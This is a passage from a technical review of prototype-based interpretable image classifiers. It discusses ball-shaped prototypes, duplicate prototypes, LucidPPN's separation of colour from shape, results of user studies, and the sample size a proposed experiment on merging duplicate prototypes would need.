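$$\min\left(\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon},\ \log\frac{r+1}{r+\epsilon}\right), \qquad d^2 = \lVert z - c\rVert^2$$

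where $r$ is a size that the model learns. Every patch with $d^2$ of at most $r$ gets the same score, so every training patch in that region is an equally valid picture of the prototype. If one prototype's patches are all red but differ in shape, and another's all show the same hooked beak in different colours, the user can tell what each stands for. The model does not need projection, and it drops any ball that contains no training patch.

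With a VGG-19 backbone, the new version of ProtoPNet reached 77.9% accuracy and the original reached 78.0%. The new version kept 1,993 of its 2,000 prototypes, but this is the number of non-empty balls, which may not all be distinct.

The training may even encourage duplicates. ProtoPNet's Clst term pulls only the nearest prototype towards each photograph. A ball needs to attract many patches, so Ma and colleagues pull the $k$ nearest prototypes of the class, with $k = 10$ in this version. Each class has ten prototypes, so every photograph now pulls all of them, each towards the patch closest to it, and all ten could be pulled towards the same head. This removes the small amount of variety that Clst encouraged. However, duplicates are easier to spot afterwards, because two balls that contain mostly the same patches are clearly one prototype.

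Elhadri and colleagues note that the user still has to work out what the patches have in common. People may well agree on "red", but they could easily disagree about what ten patches of brown feathers share.

### Separating colour from shape

*LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024) partly addresses this by scoring colour separately from shape and texture. One branch of the network receives a greyscale version of the photograph, so it has to rely on shape and texture. The other receives the photograph shrunk to the size of the feature grid and processes each cell separately, so it relies mostly on colour. For each prototype, the model multiplies the two activation maps and takes the highest value. A head that matches at 0.9 in shape and 0.2 in colour gets 0.18, and the user sees both the shape and colour scores.

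This is close to the labelling that the white pelican prototypes needed, with one row per body part and separate numbers for colour and shape. During training, a separate network divides the bird into parts, and a loss ties each prototype of a class to a different part. For every species, prototype 1 might represent the head and prototype 2 the legs. The loss directly discourages duplicates, but it is a soft penalty, so it doesn't rule them out, and the quality of the parts depends on how well the network divides the bird.

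When Pach and colleagues changed the hues of the test photographs, PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 53.0% and LucidPPN's from 81.9% to 71.7%. LucidPPN's grey branch alone stayed at 80.3%. LucidPPN therefore separates hue from shape and texture, but a grey picture still shows brightness, so white and black plumage affect both branches. It also doesn't separate shape from texture. On unaltered photographs, LucidPPN was 2.8 percentage points less accurate than PIP-Net on birds and 3.4 points more accurate on cars.

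In a user study of 60 people, half saw explanations from LucidPPN and half from PIP-Net. They were shown explanations for the two most likely species, without scores, and guessed which one the model had chosen. The LucidPPN group was right 67.9% of the time and the PIP-Net group 60.0%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The p-value of 0.044 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.09. LucidPPN's explanations also included a drawing of a bird with each part marked, which may account for some of the difference.

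### Whether fewer duplicates help people decide

Recent user studies repeat the main finding of *HIVE*. In the study for *EPIC* (2025), which adds prototypes to an already trained network, participants recognised correct predictions but had trouble identifying wrong ones. Given explanations for the two most likely classes, they picked the model's choice more often than chance. In a related task in the user study for *ProDG* (2026), which generates pictures of prototypes, participants saw one explanation built from the most strongly activated classes and one built from random classes, and chose the one that better matched the image. The results suggest that the explanations contained useful information for telling classes apart.

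*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from outside image classification. Two groups of 25 people predicted the behaviour of a program that drives a simulated car. The group that saw prototypes anticipated failures better than the group that saw no explanation, but did not report more confidence.

None of these studies varied the number of duplicates. The ratings Jia and colleagues collected for AMP come closest, but they compare different models and do not measure whether anyone made better decisions.

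It would be easy to test directly whether duplicate prototypes make one reason look like several, because merging exact copies and adding their weights leaves every class total unchanged. One group would see a ProtoPNet's explanations with the copies listed separately, and another would see them with the copies merged. Both groups would judge the same predictions, half of them wrong. If duplicates have this effect, the first group should accept more of the wrong predictions.

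The test would need more people than these studies usually recruit. In *HIVE*, participants' accuracy on ProtoPNet's wrong predictions had a standard deviation of 35.9 points. With that much variation, a study with 50 people in each group could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 200 people in each group.
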